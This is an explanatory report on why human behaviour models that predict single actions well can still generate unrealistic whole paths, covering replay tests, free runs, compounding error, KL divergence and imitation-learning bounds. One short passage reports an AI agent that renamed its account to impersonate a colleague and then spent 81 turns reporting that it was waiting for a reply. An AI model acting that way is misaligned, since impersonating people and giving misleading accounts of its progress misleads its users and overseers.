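# Why predicting single human actions accurately does not yield accurate whole decision paths

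## What is the difference between predicting a person's next action and predicting their whole path?

A human model is a computer program that estimates the probability of each action a person might take in a given situation. Researchers train these models on records of human behavior, such as moves from online chess games, clicks from shopping sessions, and choices by volunteers in psychology experiments. Some models predict the next action well, but when one generates many actions in a row on its own, the sequence can look quite unlike anything a person would do.

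This gap arises in sequential tasks, where each action changes the situation for the next one. For example, an online shopper who wants a kettle might type a search, open a product page, go back to the list, open another page and buy. The situation, or "state", is what the shopper sees at a given step, often together with the history of the session. An action is what the shopper does at that step, such as scrolling, clicking, adding to the cart or leaving. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and a human model is a policy fitted to people's behavior. The path, or "trajectory", is the whole sequence of situations and actions, and the horizon, T, is the number of steps in it.

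The kettle session has a horizon of 5, but real horizons vary a good deal. In *USERARENA*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) assembled 64,729 sessions from a large Asian shopping platform. The sessions averaged about nine actions, while the paths formed by joining each person's repeated visits averaged 86.

### From recorded paths to a next-action predictor

The standard way to build a human model is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions by supervised learning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the method in two steps. The modeller first splits the recorded paths into pairs, each containing a situation and the action that followed it, so a five-step path becomes five separate training examples. The modeller then adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average mismatch between its output and the recorded actions.

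Cloning changes in two ways when the aim is to model people. First, the model drops the textbook assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained a chess program called Maia to predict the move a human at a given skill level will play, rather than the move they should play. If players at that level tend to blunder in some position, the blunder is the right prediction. Second, *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes cloning as learning the single most likely action in each state, but a model of people needs the probability of every action, because people in the same situation do different things.

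Every situation in these records resulted from a person's own actions. The training data therefore contain no example of where the model's choices would lead, and its errors can put it in situations unlike any it trained on, a problem called distribution shift.

### The replay test and the free run

Researchers have two ways to test a model that predicts human actions. In a replay test, the model receives each recorded situation from a path that a real person took and predicts what the person did next. The tester marks each prediction right or wrong, then moves on to the next recorded situation whatever the model predicted. In a free run, the model starts from the same first situation, but its own actions determine each later situation until the task ends. Zhao and colleagues call these "Replay" and "Rollout".

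Suppose the only fault in a model of the kettle shopper is that it gives buying the highest probability on the first product page. For simplicity, assume the model always takes its most probable action in the free run.

| Step | The person's action | Prediction in the replay test | Action in the free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for "kettle" | Searches for "kettle" | Searches for "kettle" |
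| 2 | Opens the steel kettle | Opens the steel kettle | Opens the steel kettle |
| 3 | Goes back to the list | **Buys the steel kettle** | **Buys the steel kettle** |
| 4 | Opens the glass kettle | Opens the glass kettle | (session over) |
| 5 | Buys the glass kettle | Buys the glass kettle | (session over) |

This model scores four out of five in the replay test. Its wrong guess at step 3 loses only one mark because step 4 starts from the list of results, where the real shopper went. In the free run, the same error orders the wrong kettle and ends the session two steps early, so the model never reaches steps 4 and 5, which it predicted correctly in the replay test. A milder error, such as opening a third kettle, would not end the session, but every later page could still differ from the recorded one.

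*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with two slot machines, one of which pays out more often until the two swap without warning. People notice after a while and switch machines. Suppose a person plays 100 rounds and switches once. A model that always repeats the person's previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices that have a predecessor, missing only the switch, which the experimenters designed the task to study. If the model runs on its own, repeating its own previous choice instead of the person's, it stays with the first machine forever.

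A replay test needs only records, but a free run requires an environment that responds to the simulated person's actions. Zhao and colleagues had to rebuild the platform's pages so that a simulated shopper could click on products the real shopper had passed over. This takes much more work, which may be partly why replay scores are so common.

A planner (a program that chooses its own actions by predicting their consequences) must predict, several steps ahead, how a person would respond to things that may never have happened to them. No record covers those steps, so the human model has to build each prediction on its own earlier ones. A replay score is only indirect evidence of how well the model will do this. In driving, according to *Closing the Loop* (2025), performance ultimately depends on how the prediction and planning algorithms interact.

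Driving researchers and some psychologists use "open-loop" to mean opposite things. In driving research, it means a replay test. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) uses "open-loop" for scoring a model on part of the original dataset and "closed-loop" for giving the model control of the car. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) follows the same usage, as does *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025), which equates "open-loop" with one-step prediction. Some psychologists use the term for a free run. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) call a simulation "open-loop" when they feed the model's own responses back into it, and Namazova and colleagues do the same. To avoid confusion, the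 rest of this report uses "replay test" and "free run" instead.

### Scoring single steps

Per-step accuracy is the share of steps in a replay test at which the model's most probable action is the one the person took. In chess, it is called move-matching accuracy. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1% for Maia-3, a successor to Maia, on 884,049 positions from online games.

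Such a percentage depends heavily on which steps are counted. The chess test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and positions from the point where a player first has under 30 seconds left. In the shopping records, scrolling down the main feed makes up 38% of all actions, so a model that always predicted "scroll down" would score 38%. Zhao and colleagues therefore drop scrolling from their accuracy score and give each remaining type of action equal weight. They also count a predicted click as correct only if it is on the right product.

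Accuracy ignores how confident the model was. If the person goes back to the list, a model that gave this action 51% and a model that gave it 99% both score a hit. Log loss separates them. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the person took:

log loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the person's action, and the sum runs over all T steps. A lower log loss is better. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the action the person took gives a loss of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Binz and colleagues report an average loss of 0.44 for Centaur, a language model that they trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, and 0.58 for the same model without that training. These losses correspond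 to geometric mean probabilities of about 0.64 and 0.56 on the choices people made. For chess, *UniMaia* (2026) uses a simpler related measure, the probability assigned to the human's move, and reports it separately from accuracy.

Both scores come from replay tests. A low log loss means that the model's probabilities fit the situations people reached, but it doesn't show how well they fit other situations.

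### Three meanings of path-level accuracy

Path-level accuracy is how closely free runs match real paths, and "match" can mean at least three things.

In the strictest sense, predicting a whole path means that the free run reproduces the exact pages one shopper visits, in the same order. The kettle model fails this test at step 3.

In a looser sense, predicting whole paths means that many free runs, taken together, have the same distribution as many real paths, though no simulated session has to match a particular real one. Zhao and colleagues check this by comparing the average number of actions per session and what real and simulated shoppers do first after opening a product page (go back, add to the cart, buy, end the session or open something further). They also group shoppers by past activity, tendency to buy and breadth of interests, and make the comparison within each group, because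 a simulator can get the overall average right while making everybody alike. Binz and colleagues raise the same point about a laboratory task in which some people repeat what was rewarded before, others reason from a mental map of the task, and others mix the two. A model of the average participant would produce only the mixed strategy.

The third meaning concerns only outcomes. Zhao and colleagues give each session one of four labels: purchase, cart only, browsing only, or cut off at the step limit. They compare how often each label occurs in real and simulated sessions. The kettle model does well by this measure because both it and the person bought a kettle, even though the model skipped the comparison and bought a different product. Which meaning matters depends on the use. A shop forecasting its total sales can tolerate wrong paths if the errors cancel out, but an assistant that has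 to step in at the right moment with a particular customer needs the path to be right.

### The ceiling set by human randomness

In the strictest sense, predicting a path means getting every action right, and even a perfect model can't always do that. Suppose that shoppers on the first product page go back to the list 60% of the time and buy at once 40% of the time, and that nothing in the situation reveals which a given shopper will do. A perfect model gives these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, but its best single guess, "goes back", is still wrong 40% of the time. Each further uncertain step lowers the chance of getting the entire path right.

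Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this remainder the irreducible error, which is the expected error of the best possible prediction rule given the available information. They estimated it with a lookup table, using data that included 23,137 choices in 486 simple two-player games. In these games, each player picks one of three actions, and a payoff table determines the result. For each game, the lookup table predicts the action chosen most often in the training data. With enough players per game, no rule that uses only the payoffs can do noticeably better. The lookup table was still wrong on 41%, 34% and 27% of choices in three sets of games, compared with 67% for random guessing. The 27% figure comes from games in which one action looked clearly better than the others, so more people chose it.

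Some of that 41% reflects differences between players who each had steady habits, rather than randomness in individual choices, because the lookup table pools all players. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note the same barrier in chess. A model that makes one prediction per position cannot match players of every skill level, because players of different skill make different moves. Giving the model each player's rating raises the maximum accuracy it can reach. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that error is irreducible only relative to a given set of information.

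Even very good information about a person does not predict their responses perfectly, though. Someone's own earlier answer to the same question is about as good a predictor as one could hope for. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which presents a dataset for building digital copies of survey respondents, compared people's answers with their earlier ones and found average agreement of 81.72% across 17 tasks. The measure gives partial credit for numerical answers that come close, and the tasks were survey experiments rather than steps in a sequence, so the number does not transfer directly to shopping or chess.

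It is hard to tell how much of a model's error comes from this randomness and how much from misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true behaviour. Ger, Shahar and Shahar (2024), in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, propose training a flexible neural network on the same choices to see whether it predicts much better. If it does, the original model was missing a pattern; otherwise, most of the remaining error is probably noise. They first tested this on simulated decision-makers whose true rules they knew, and the network predicted better than every model except the true rule.

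The ceiling applies to single choices and exact paths, but not in the same way to the distribution of paths or to outcomes. A model that had exactly the right probabilities at every step, given the full history, and sampled its actions from them would reproduce both across enough free runs. Always taking the most probable action would send every simulated shopper back to the list, when four in ten should buy. Sampling gets the proportions right, but it matches a given shopper's action at that step only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for always taking the most probable action. Zhao and colleagues therefore have their simulators take the most probable output in replay tests and sample in free runs. Human randomness therefore does not explain why free runs contain too many purchases or sessions half the usual length.

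## How accurate must each step be for a long path to come out right?

A model can get 95% of single steps right and still get most 20-step paths wrong. If its chance of a correct prediction is p at every step, regardless of what happened at the other steps, it gets a whole path of n steps right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% per step, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

| Per-step accuracy | 5 steps all right | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Longest path with at least an even chance |
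|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 692 steps |

A path of 20 steps at 95% accuracy and a path of 100 steps at 99% are almost equally likely to be perfect, because both contain one error on average. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that, in general, if each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance of a perfect path is at most e^(−εn), where εn is the expected number of errors. With one expected error, that chance is at most 37%.

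Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps. A model with per-step accuracy p can complete about ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of a perfect path falls to s. A 50% chance of getting 100 steps all right requires 99.3% accuracy per step. The same chance requires 92.6% for the average shopping session of nine actions and 99.2% for the joined-up paths of 86 actions. At Maia-3's 57.1% accuracy in chess, ten predictions in a row would all be right about once in 270 attempts. Sinha and colleagues find the arithmetic encouraging, because a seemingly tiny gain in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, makes the path a model can complete ten times longer.

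The p in this formula is the score from a replay test, but it also applies to free runs, because until its first mistake a model running on its own faces the same situations the person did (provided the environment responds in the same way). After that mistake, the path can no longer be an exact match. The mistake may cause further errors that make the path much worse, but these don't affect the exact-match result.

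What the formula does need is that accuracy is constant and that errors are independent. Neither is likely to hold for models of people.

### Errors cluster

Suppose a model predicts 90% of people perfectly and does no better than a coin flip on the other 10%. About 90% of its 20-step paths are exact, because all its errors fall on the same 10% of people. The formula gives only 36%, based on the model's average accuracy of 95%.

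Errors can also cluster on particular steps, in which case the formula overestimates how many paths are exactly right. If a model always gets 18 steps of a path right and has a 50% chance on each of the other two, its average accuracy is again 95%, but only 25% of its paths are exact. The slot-machine model that always repeats the person's last choice is an extreme case. It gets 98 of 99 choices right, which by the formula should make 37% of its paths exact, but none are, because it always misses the switch.

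If average accuracy is 95% per step over 20 steps, the share of paths predicted entirely correctly can range from 0%, if every path contains one error, to 95%, if every step is wrong for 5% of people and right for everyone else.

*LEAD* (2026) reports that language models' errors in solving puzzles can cluster at particular steps. In Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, most steps had an error rate near zero, but on the larger boards a few had error rates above 50%. The hard steps differed between models. In the Tower of Hanoi, error rates stayed low throughout, at 8% or less for one of the models.

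*Beyond pass@1* (2026) seems to be mistaken in arguing that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than the formula predicts. The derivation starts from the true premise that correlation increases the variance of the number of errors. But if the average number of errors stays the same, a larger variance can mean more paths with no errors as well as more paths with many. In the example with 90% and 10% of people, the paper's bound would allow at most 0.5% of 20-step paths to be perfect, but the real share is 90%.

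An experiment in *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) allows a fairly clean test of the formula, though on software rather than people. Language models read the code of a small program, such as a shopping cart or a bank ledger, and an edit to its code or stored data. They then predicted the program's responses to 40 further calls. In one condition, each prompt showed the correct responses to recent calls, as in a replay test. In another, it showed the model's own earlier predictions, as in a free run. One model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, predicted 75.1% of responses exactly in the replay condition. The table compares the formula with the share of this model's 255 free runs that still had no errors after k calls.

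| Calls (k) | Formula with one accuracy, 0.751ᵏ | Formula with a separate accuracy for each program | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.9% | 26.6% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 0.001% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

By 40 calls, the simple formula is wrong by a factor of about a thousand. Most of the discrepancy disappears once each of the six programs gets its own accuracy, which ranged from 62.8% for a file system to 91.9% for a login service. The long error-free runs came mostly from the easy programs, in other words. (The last observed figure is only three runs, so it's a rough one.)

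There is also some evidence about people, from a standard test on instructional videos. A model is given views of a scene before and after someone performs a few actions, and has to name the actions in order. *ViterbiPlanNet* (Seminara, Moltisanti and Furnari, 2026) set up a common protocol that reports both the average accuracy at each position and the share of sequences that match exactly. Under that protocol, the model in *Contrastive Energy Fields for Inference-Time Procedure Planning in Instructional Videos* (Afham, Reich and colleagues, 2026) got 64.1% of positions right on three-action sequences and matched 39.6% of the sequences exactly, where the formula gives 26%. On four-action sequences it got 57.5% of positions right and matched 24.8% of sequences, where the formula gives 11%. The errors clearly aren't independent. One likely reason is that the model first predicts the overall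 task, such as grilling a steak, and then considers only actions that belong to it, so predicting the wrong task can make every action wrong. This isn't a replay test, because the model predicts the whole sequence at once and is given the final scene.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. It tested 19 AI agents on office-style software jobs, first one at a time and then in chains of 20. Multiplying the single-job success rates predicts that 41% of the chains would succeed, but 74% did. The difference arises partly because the grading doesn't recheck every intermediate job in a chain. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlated competence, meaning that an agent that can handle the early jobs in a given software environment tends to handle the later ones too.

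### People don't repeat themselves exactly

Even with the right formula, exact match can be the wrong measure, because a perfect model and a terrible one can get the same score. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 20 times. A perfect model of the coin matches the whole sequence about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and so does a model that predicts heads every time.

People are less random than coins, but their paths also quickly become hard to predict. If a path contains ten separate choices, each as uncertain as the shoppers' 60/40 split, the best single guess at the whole path is right 0.6% of the time. A perfect model that samples its actions matches a given person's whole path 0.14% of the time.

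People's physical movements vary too. In *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information* (2026), eight people walked the same set of routes, and their paths deviated from the average path by a mean of 0.17 metres, and by more when they turned or sped up. In *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained to minimise its error on such varied behaviour hedges between the plausible futures or averages them. For example, if some people walk left around a table and others walk right, the average of their paths goes through the table.

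Accepting any path that completes the task makes sense for testing whether an agent is competent, but it doesn't help much with a model of human behavior, because many paths could complete the task without resembling what people do. Mind2Web, a collection of 2,000 web tasks such as renting the cheapest SUV, contains only one recorded path per task even when several would work. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (2025) therefore adds alternative valid actions to the answer key.

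### A few steps decide the outcome

Per-step accuracy counts every step equally, but steps are rarely equally important. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, and those two caused the run to fail.

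Per-step accuracy can be high when outcomes are poor, or low when they are good. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), an AI model called Jev played 5,000 hands of blackjack. Jev chose the mathematically best action in 90.0% of its decisions and won 42.6% of hands. A crude rule that takes another card only when the total is below 12 chose the best action in just 68.6% of decisions, but also won 42.6% of hands. Perfect play won 44.0%, so choosing the best action more often could raise the win rate only slightly.

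In a set of household tasks played as text games, Jev agreed with an expert program on only 17.9% of steps but completed 35.1% of the tasks, over runs that averaged about 38 steps. The formula would give a completion rate of practically zero. Jev could disagree with the expert and still succeed partly because the expert searches for objects in a fixed order, and other orders work as well. In a set of cooking games, however, one wrong action often made success impossible. In 9 of the 15 games that Jev failed, it cooked an ingredient in a way the recipe didn't call for, which no later action could undo.

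These are AI agents, and "right" means optimal or expert play rather than what a person would do. But the kettle example has the same structure, because a wrongly predicted purchase ends the session.

When researchers can put a value on each action, they can weight each error by how much value it loses. Deußer and colleagues did this for blackjack and found that Jev lost 0.010 of expected return per decision, compared with 0.047 for the crude rule. This is harder for models of human behavior, because how much a wrong prediction matters depends on what the prediction is for.

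### Comparing whole distributions of paths

A better approach to all this is to compare the probabilities of whole paths. A human model already provides them. As Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, explain for drivers choosing one road after another, the probabilities at each junction together determine a probability for every possible route, and nobody has to list the routes. (They also warn that a model can be accurate at each junction without ever reaching the destination.)

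The usual way to compare two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a single step, let p(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and q(a) the probability that the model gives to it. Then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

where the sum runs over all possible actions. The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If people go back to the list 60% of the time and the model's figure is 53%, the divergence is about 0.01 nats. If the model's figure is 57.8%, it is about 0.001 nats.

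The same definition works for whole paths. Let P be the probability distribution of human paths and Q that of the model's free runs. The probability of a path is a product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The probabilities of how the environment responds are the same for the person and the model, so they cancel. What remains is the chain rule:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[ D(pₜ‖qₜ) ]

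Here pₜ and qₜ are the person's and the model's probabilities at step t, given everything that has happened so far. E is the average over the situations that people reach at that step. The divergence between whole paths is the sum of the average per-step divergences along human paths.

This avoids several of the problems above. The chain rule holds however much the steps depend on one another, so the sum is valid whether or not errors cluster. A perfect model of 20 coin flips has a divergence of zero. The result is about free runs, but every term on the right-hand side is an average over situations that people reached, which a replay test provides.

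A divergence of 1 nat doesn't mean much by itself, so the last step is to convert it. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, where an event is anything that either happens on a path or doesn't, such as "the shopper buys something" or "the session lasts more than 50 steps". It runs from 0 to 1. Pinsker's inequality limits it:

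total variation distance ≤ √(D/2)

Over 100 steps, 0.01 nats per step adds up to 1 nat, and the limit is 0.71. With 0.001 nats per step, the total is 0.1 nats, and the limit is 0.22.

Suppose 30% of real shoppers buy something. A limit of 0.22 guarantees that between 8% and 52% of simulated shoppers do, while a limit of 0.71 allows any share from 0% to 100%. To guarantee that the simulated share is within five percentage points of the real one over 100 steps, the model would need a divergence of no more than 0.00005 nats per step, which is roughly the divergence between predictions of 59.5% and 60%.

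The actual error can be a large fraction of the limit that the inequality gives. Suppose people choose the left of two slot machines 60% of the time, independently in each of 100 rounds, and the model predicts 53%. The model is off by only seven percentage points in any one round, but the error is in the same direction every time, so it adds up. About 76% of people choose the left machine at least 57 times, but only 24% of the model's free runs do. The difference on this one simple event is 0.52, and the limit is 0.71.

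In other cases the limit is far too high. Suppose the model is perfect for nine people in ten and has a divergence of 10 nats for the tenth, and the first situation shows which group a person belongs to. The average divergence is still 1 nat, but because the model is wrong about only a tenth of the population, the predicted probability of any event can be off by at most 0.10.

A small divergence is therefore reassuring, but a large one is inconclusive, because above 2 nats Pinsker's inequality gives a limit greater than 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway. Even a small divergence can allow large relative errors on rare events. If 1% of human drives end in a crash, a limit of 0.22 allows the model's crash rate to be anywhere from 0% to 23%. The limit also doesn't account for how bad an event is, unless someone specifies that separately.

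In practice, nobody knows the true human probabilities either. A model's log loss is its divergence plus an unavoidable part that comes from human randomness, and a replay test measures only the total. But the unavoidable part is the same for every model given the same information, so subtracting one model's loss from another's cancels it. Centaur's loss of 0.44 was 0.14 lower than that of the same language model without the extra training. The model without that training must therefore have a divergence of at least about 0.14 nats per choice. If that average held throughout a task, the total would pass 2 nats within 15 choices, after which Pinsker's inequality would guarantee nothing about the model's free runs.

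## How do a model's own errors lead it into unfamiliar situations?

A replay test measures how often a model would leave the path a person took, but not what it would do afterwards, starting from the situation its mistake led to.

Suppose a model of online shoppers picks the right action on 99% of the pages that real shoppers reached. When it runs on its own, it eventually makes a mistake, such as typing "kettlekettle" into the search box, and the shop returns an empty list of results. Hardly any real shoppers saw that page, so the training data contain almost no examples of what people do there. A person would probably correct the search, but the model may keep scrolling as if the page listed products. The session then has a history that no real session has, which makes the next prediction even worse. The 99% figure doesn't apply to these pages because it was measured only on pages that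 real shoppers reached.

This is distribution shift, which many papers, such as *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), call "covariate shift". Such a shift often has a cause outside the model, as when a hospital uses a diagnostic program that another hospital trained on different patients. Here the model causes the shift itself, even if the shop and its customers stay the same. Compounding error occurs when earlier errors cause later ones in this way, so that the total grows faster than the number of steps.

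Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. In *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, Syed and Schapire point out that this assumption fails when a model takes a sequence of actions, because the model's situation at step 20 depends on its own actions in steps 1 to 19, while the recorded situations depend on what people did in those steps.

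### An early example from driving

Dean Pomerleau, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recognised the problem in the late 1980s. He had built a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a laser range finder and a very coarse camera image. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau describes training the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. On new pictures, it chose a steering direction within two positions of the correct one, out of 45, about 90% of the time. It could also drive the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but warned that it would need examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving.

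Pomerleau explains the difficulty more fully in a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person who drives well stays in the middle of the road, so a recording of that person contains no examples of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, and adjusted the driver's steering direction to correct for the shift. With these extra images, the network learned from about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, and then drove the van at up to 20.

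The trick works because we can use geometry to calculate how to steer back to the middle of a road, but we have no similar formula for what a shopper does when a search returns no results.

More recordings of the same kind don't solve the problem either. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, recorded a person playing Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. They used behaviour cloning to train a simple model to steer from the image on the screen. The model kept falling off the track, and extra laps of human driving made no difference, because the laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports three to four falls per lap and rules out underfitting and overfitting as causes. The model was flexible enough to predict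 the driver's steering, and it did well in a replay test, predicting new recordings about as well as the ones it had trained on.

The same team found an even clearer case in the game Super Mario Bros., where the demonstrator was a planning program rather than a person. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The cloned model sometimes walked right up to an obstacle and stood there, because its training data had no examples of what to do from that position.

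### The worst case grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much damage this can do. They suppose that every step has a cost between 0 and 1. The user of the model chooses what counts as a cost, for example 1 for each step that the kart spends off the track. Let π* be the person's policy and π̂ the model's, and let J be the expected total cost of following a policy for T steps. Finally, let ε be the model's error rate in a replay test, meaning the average chance per step that it picks a different action from the person's. Then

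J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

In a short proof, close to one by Syed and Schapire, the person and the model start in the same situation, and the environment responds to the same actions in the same way.

- As long as they choose the same actions, they pass through the same situations and pay the same costs.
- The chance that they ever choose differently is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
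- After they part, a replay test gives no information about the model, so the proof assumes the worst. The model pays 1 at every step where the person would have paid nothing, which adds at most T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε. One factor of T is the number of steps at which the model can make an error, and the other is the maximum number of steps an error can affect.

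In practice, the number of steps the model spends off the person's path depends on whether it returns after an error. Suppose it makes an error on 1% of the steps it takes on the path (ε = 0.01). If it never returns after its first error, the probability that it is still on the path after t steps is 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of steps off the path is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ over all T steps. If something corrects each error at once, the expected number is only Tε. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the model has a 10% chance of returning at each step and so stays off the path for ten steps on average, if the task lasts that long.

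| Steps (T) | Off the path if it never returns | If it returns after ten steps on average | If each error is corrected at once | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 50 | 10.9 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 8.4 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 114.3 | 17.4 | 2 | 400 |

Between 50 and 100 steps, the number in the second column more than triples, the numbers in the next two columns roughly double, and the bound quadruples. At 100 steps the bound permits an extra cost of 100, which guarantees nothing because the total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100 anyway. The model would have to be right 99.99% of the time for the bound to limit the extra cost to 1.

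A more careful proof could not bring the bound down from 100 to 37, because the figure of 37 is based on the assumption that errors are spread evenly over the path, so many of them come late and have few steps left to affect. If they all come early, the loss is larger. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives an example with three states. A person moves from the start to a good state and stays there, earning one point at every remaining step. The model takes a wrong turn at the first step with probability Tε, and then stays in a bad state that earns nothing. In the good state it always acts correctly. Its error rate in a replay test is Tε on the first step and zero on all the others, which averages to ε. Its expected loss is the chance of a wrong turn times the points it misses, or Tε × (T − 1).

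With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the model always takes a wrong turn at the first step. It still scores 99% in a replay test, because the tester moves it to the good state and it gets the other 99 steps right. In a free run, it loses all 99 points.

The total can grow this way even when errors aren't permanent. Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game in which a picture shows 0 or 1 and the player presses one of two buttons. In the first round, the right button is the one in the picture. After that, it is the one in the picture if the last right answer was 0, and the other one if it was 1. A player who knows the rule and has made no mistakes can follow it by looking at their own last press. But after one slip, this method gives the wrong answer every round until a second slip reverses the first. Ross and colleagues quote a formula from Kääriäinen (2006) for a problem of this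 kind. With an error rate of 1% in a replay test, it gives about 29 expected mistakes in 100 rounds.

A human model that takes the history of a session as input can have the same problem, since in a free run that history consists of its own choices. How much this matters depends on how heavily the model relies on the history. Ross and colleagues also trained programs to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue. A program that looked at each letter separately was 82% accurate. One that trained with the correct previous letter, but was tested using its own guess, reached 83.6%. Training on its own guesses raised this to 85.5%. Distribution shift therefore lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, presumably because the image of the next letter was the same whatever the program had guessed before.

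The bound is therefore a worst case, and a model with a given replay score can do far better. Later work identifies conditions under which errors grow more slowly and others under which they grow faster. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon in tasks with continuous movements, such as controlling a robot's joints.

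Ross and Bagnell's proof also assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. When shoppers split 60/40 between going back and buying, even a perfect model's unavoidable mismatches would count as errors in the bound. Syed and Schapire allow for a demonstrator who acts at random, but their general bound is 2√ε × T², again with costs of at most 1 per step. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, it is 2,000.

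They also prove a more useful version along the way. If the model's probabilities exactly match the person's in all but a share ε of situations at each step, the T²ε bound holds no matter how random the person is. But this share can't be calculated from per-step accuracy, which compares single actions rather than probabilities.

### Recoverable errors

The T² comes from assuming that one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. Bagnell suggests reading T as an "effective" horizon, meaning how long a mistake continues to have consequences. In a long shopping session, opening the wrong kettle's listing may matter for two or three pages, while buying the wrong kettle ends the session.

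Ross and colleagues quantify this with a number, u. If the model takes one wrong action and the person takes over immediately afterwards, u is the most that action can add to the total cost over the rest of the task. Errors are recoverable if u stays small as the task gets longer. If the person can undo any mistake within a few steps, u is a few steps' worth of cost. If a mistake can ruin everything that follows, as when an AI agent cooks an ingredient the wrong way and can't reverse the mistake, u can be as large as T.

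The size of u also depends on how mistakes are penalized. If the penalty depends only on whether the model does what the person would do in the situation it has reached, a wrong action adds 1 and nothing is added once the person takes over, so u is never more than 1. If the penalty depends on where the path ends, for example on whether the simulated customer buys the right product, the same mistake can add much more.

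With u in hand, there is a bound that grows only in proportion to T. The proof considers what would happen if the model acted for the first t steps and the person did the rest. Let Jₜ be the expected total cost of that arrangement. J₀ is the cost when the person does everything, and J_T is the cost when the model does everything, so the difference between them is a sum of small changes:

J(π̂) − J(π*) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_T − J_{T−1})

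In each pair of brackets, the two arrangements differ only in who acts at step t. If the model picks the same action as the person, nothing changes. Otherwise the cost rises by at most u. Each bracket is therefore at most u times the model's chance of an error at that step, and adding them up gives

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

With T = 100, ε′ = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1. If one mistake can add as much cost as ten steps (u = 10), the extra cost is at most 10.

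ε′ is the model's error rate in situations that it reached itself, because it had already been acting for t − 1 steps before the step that each bracket compares. A replay test instead measures ε, the error rate in situations that the person reached, and a low ε doesn't imply a low ε′.

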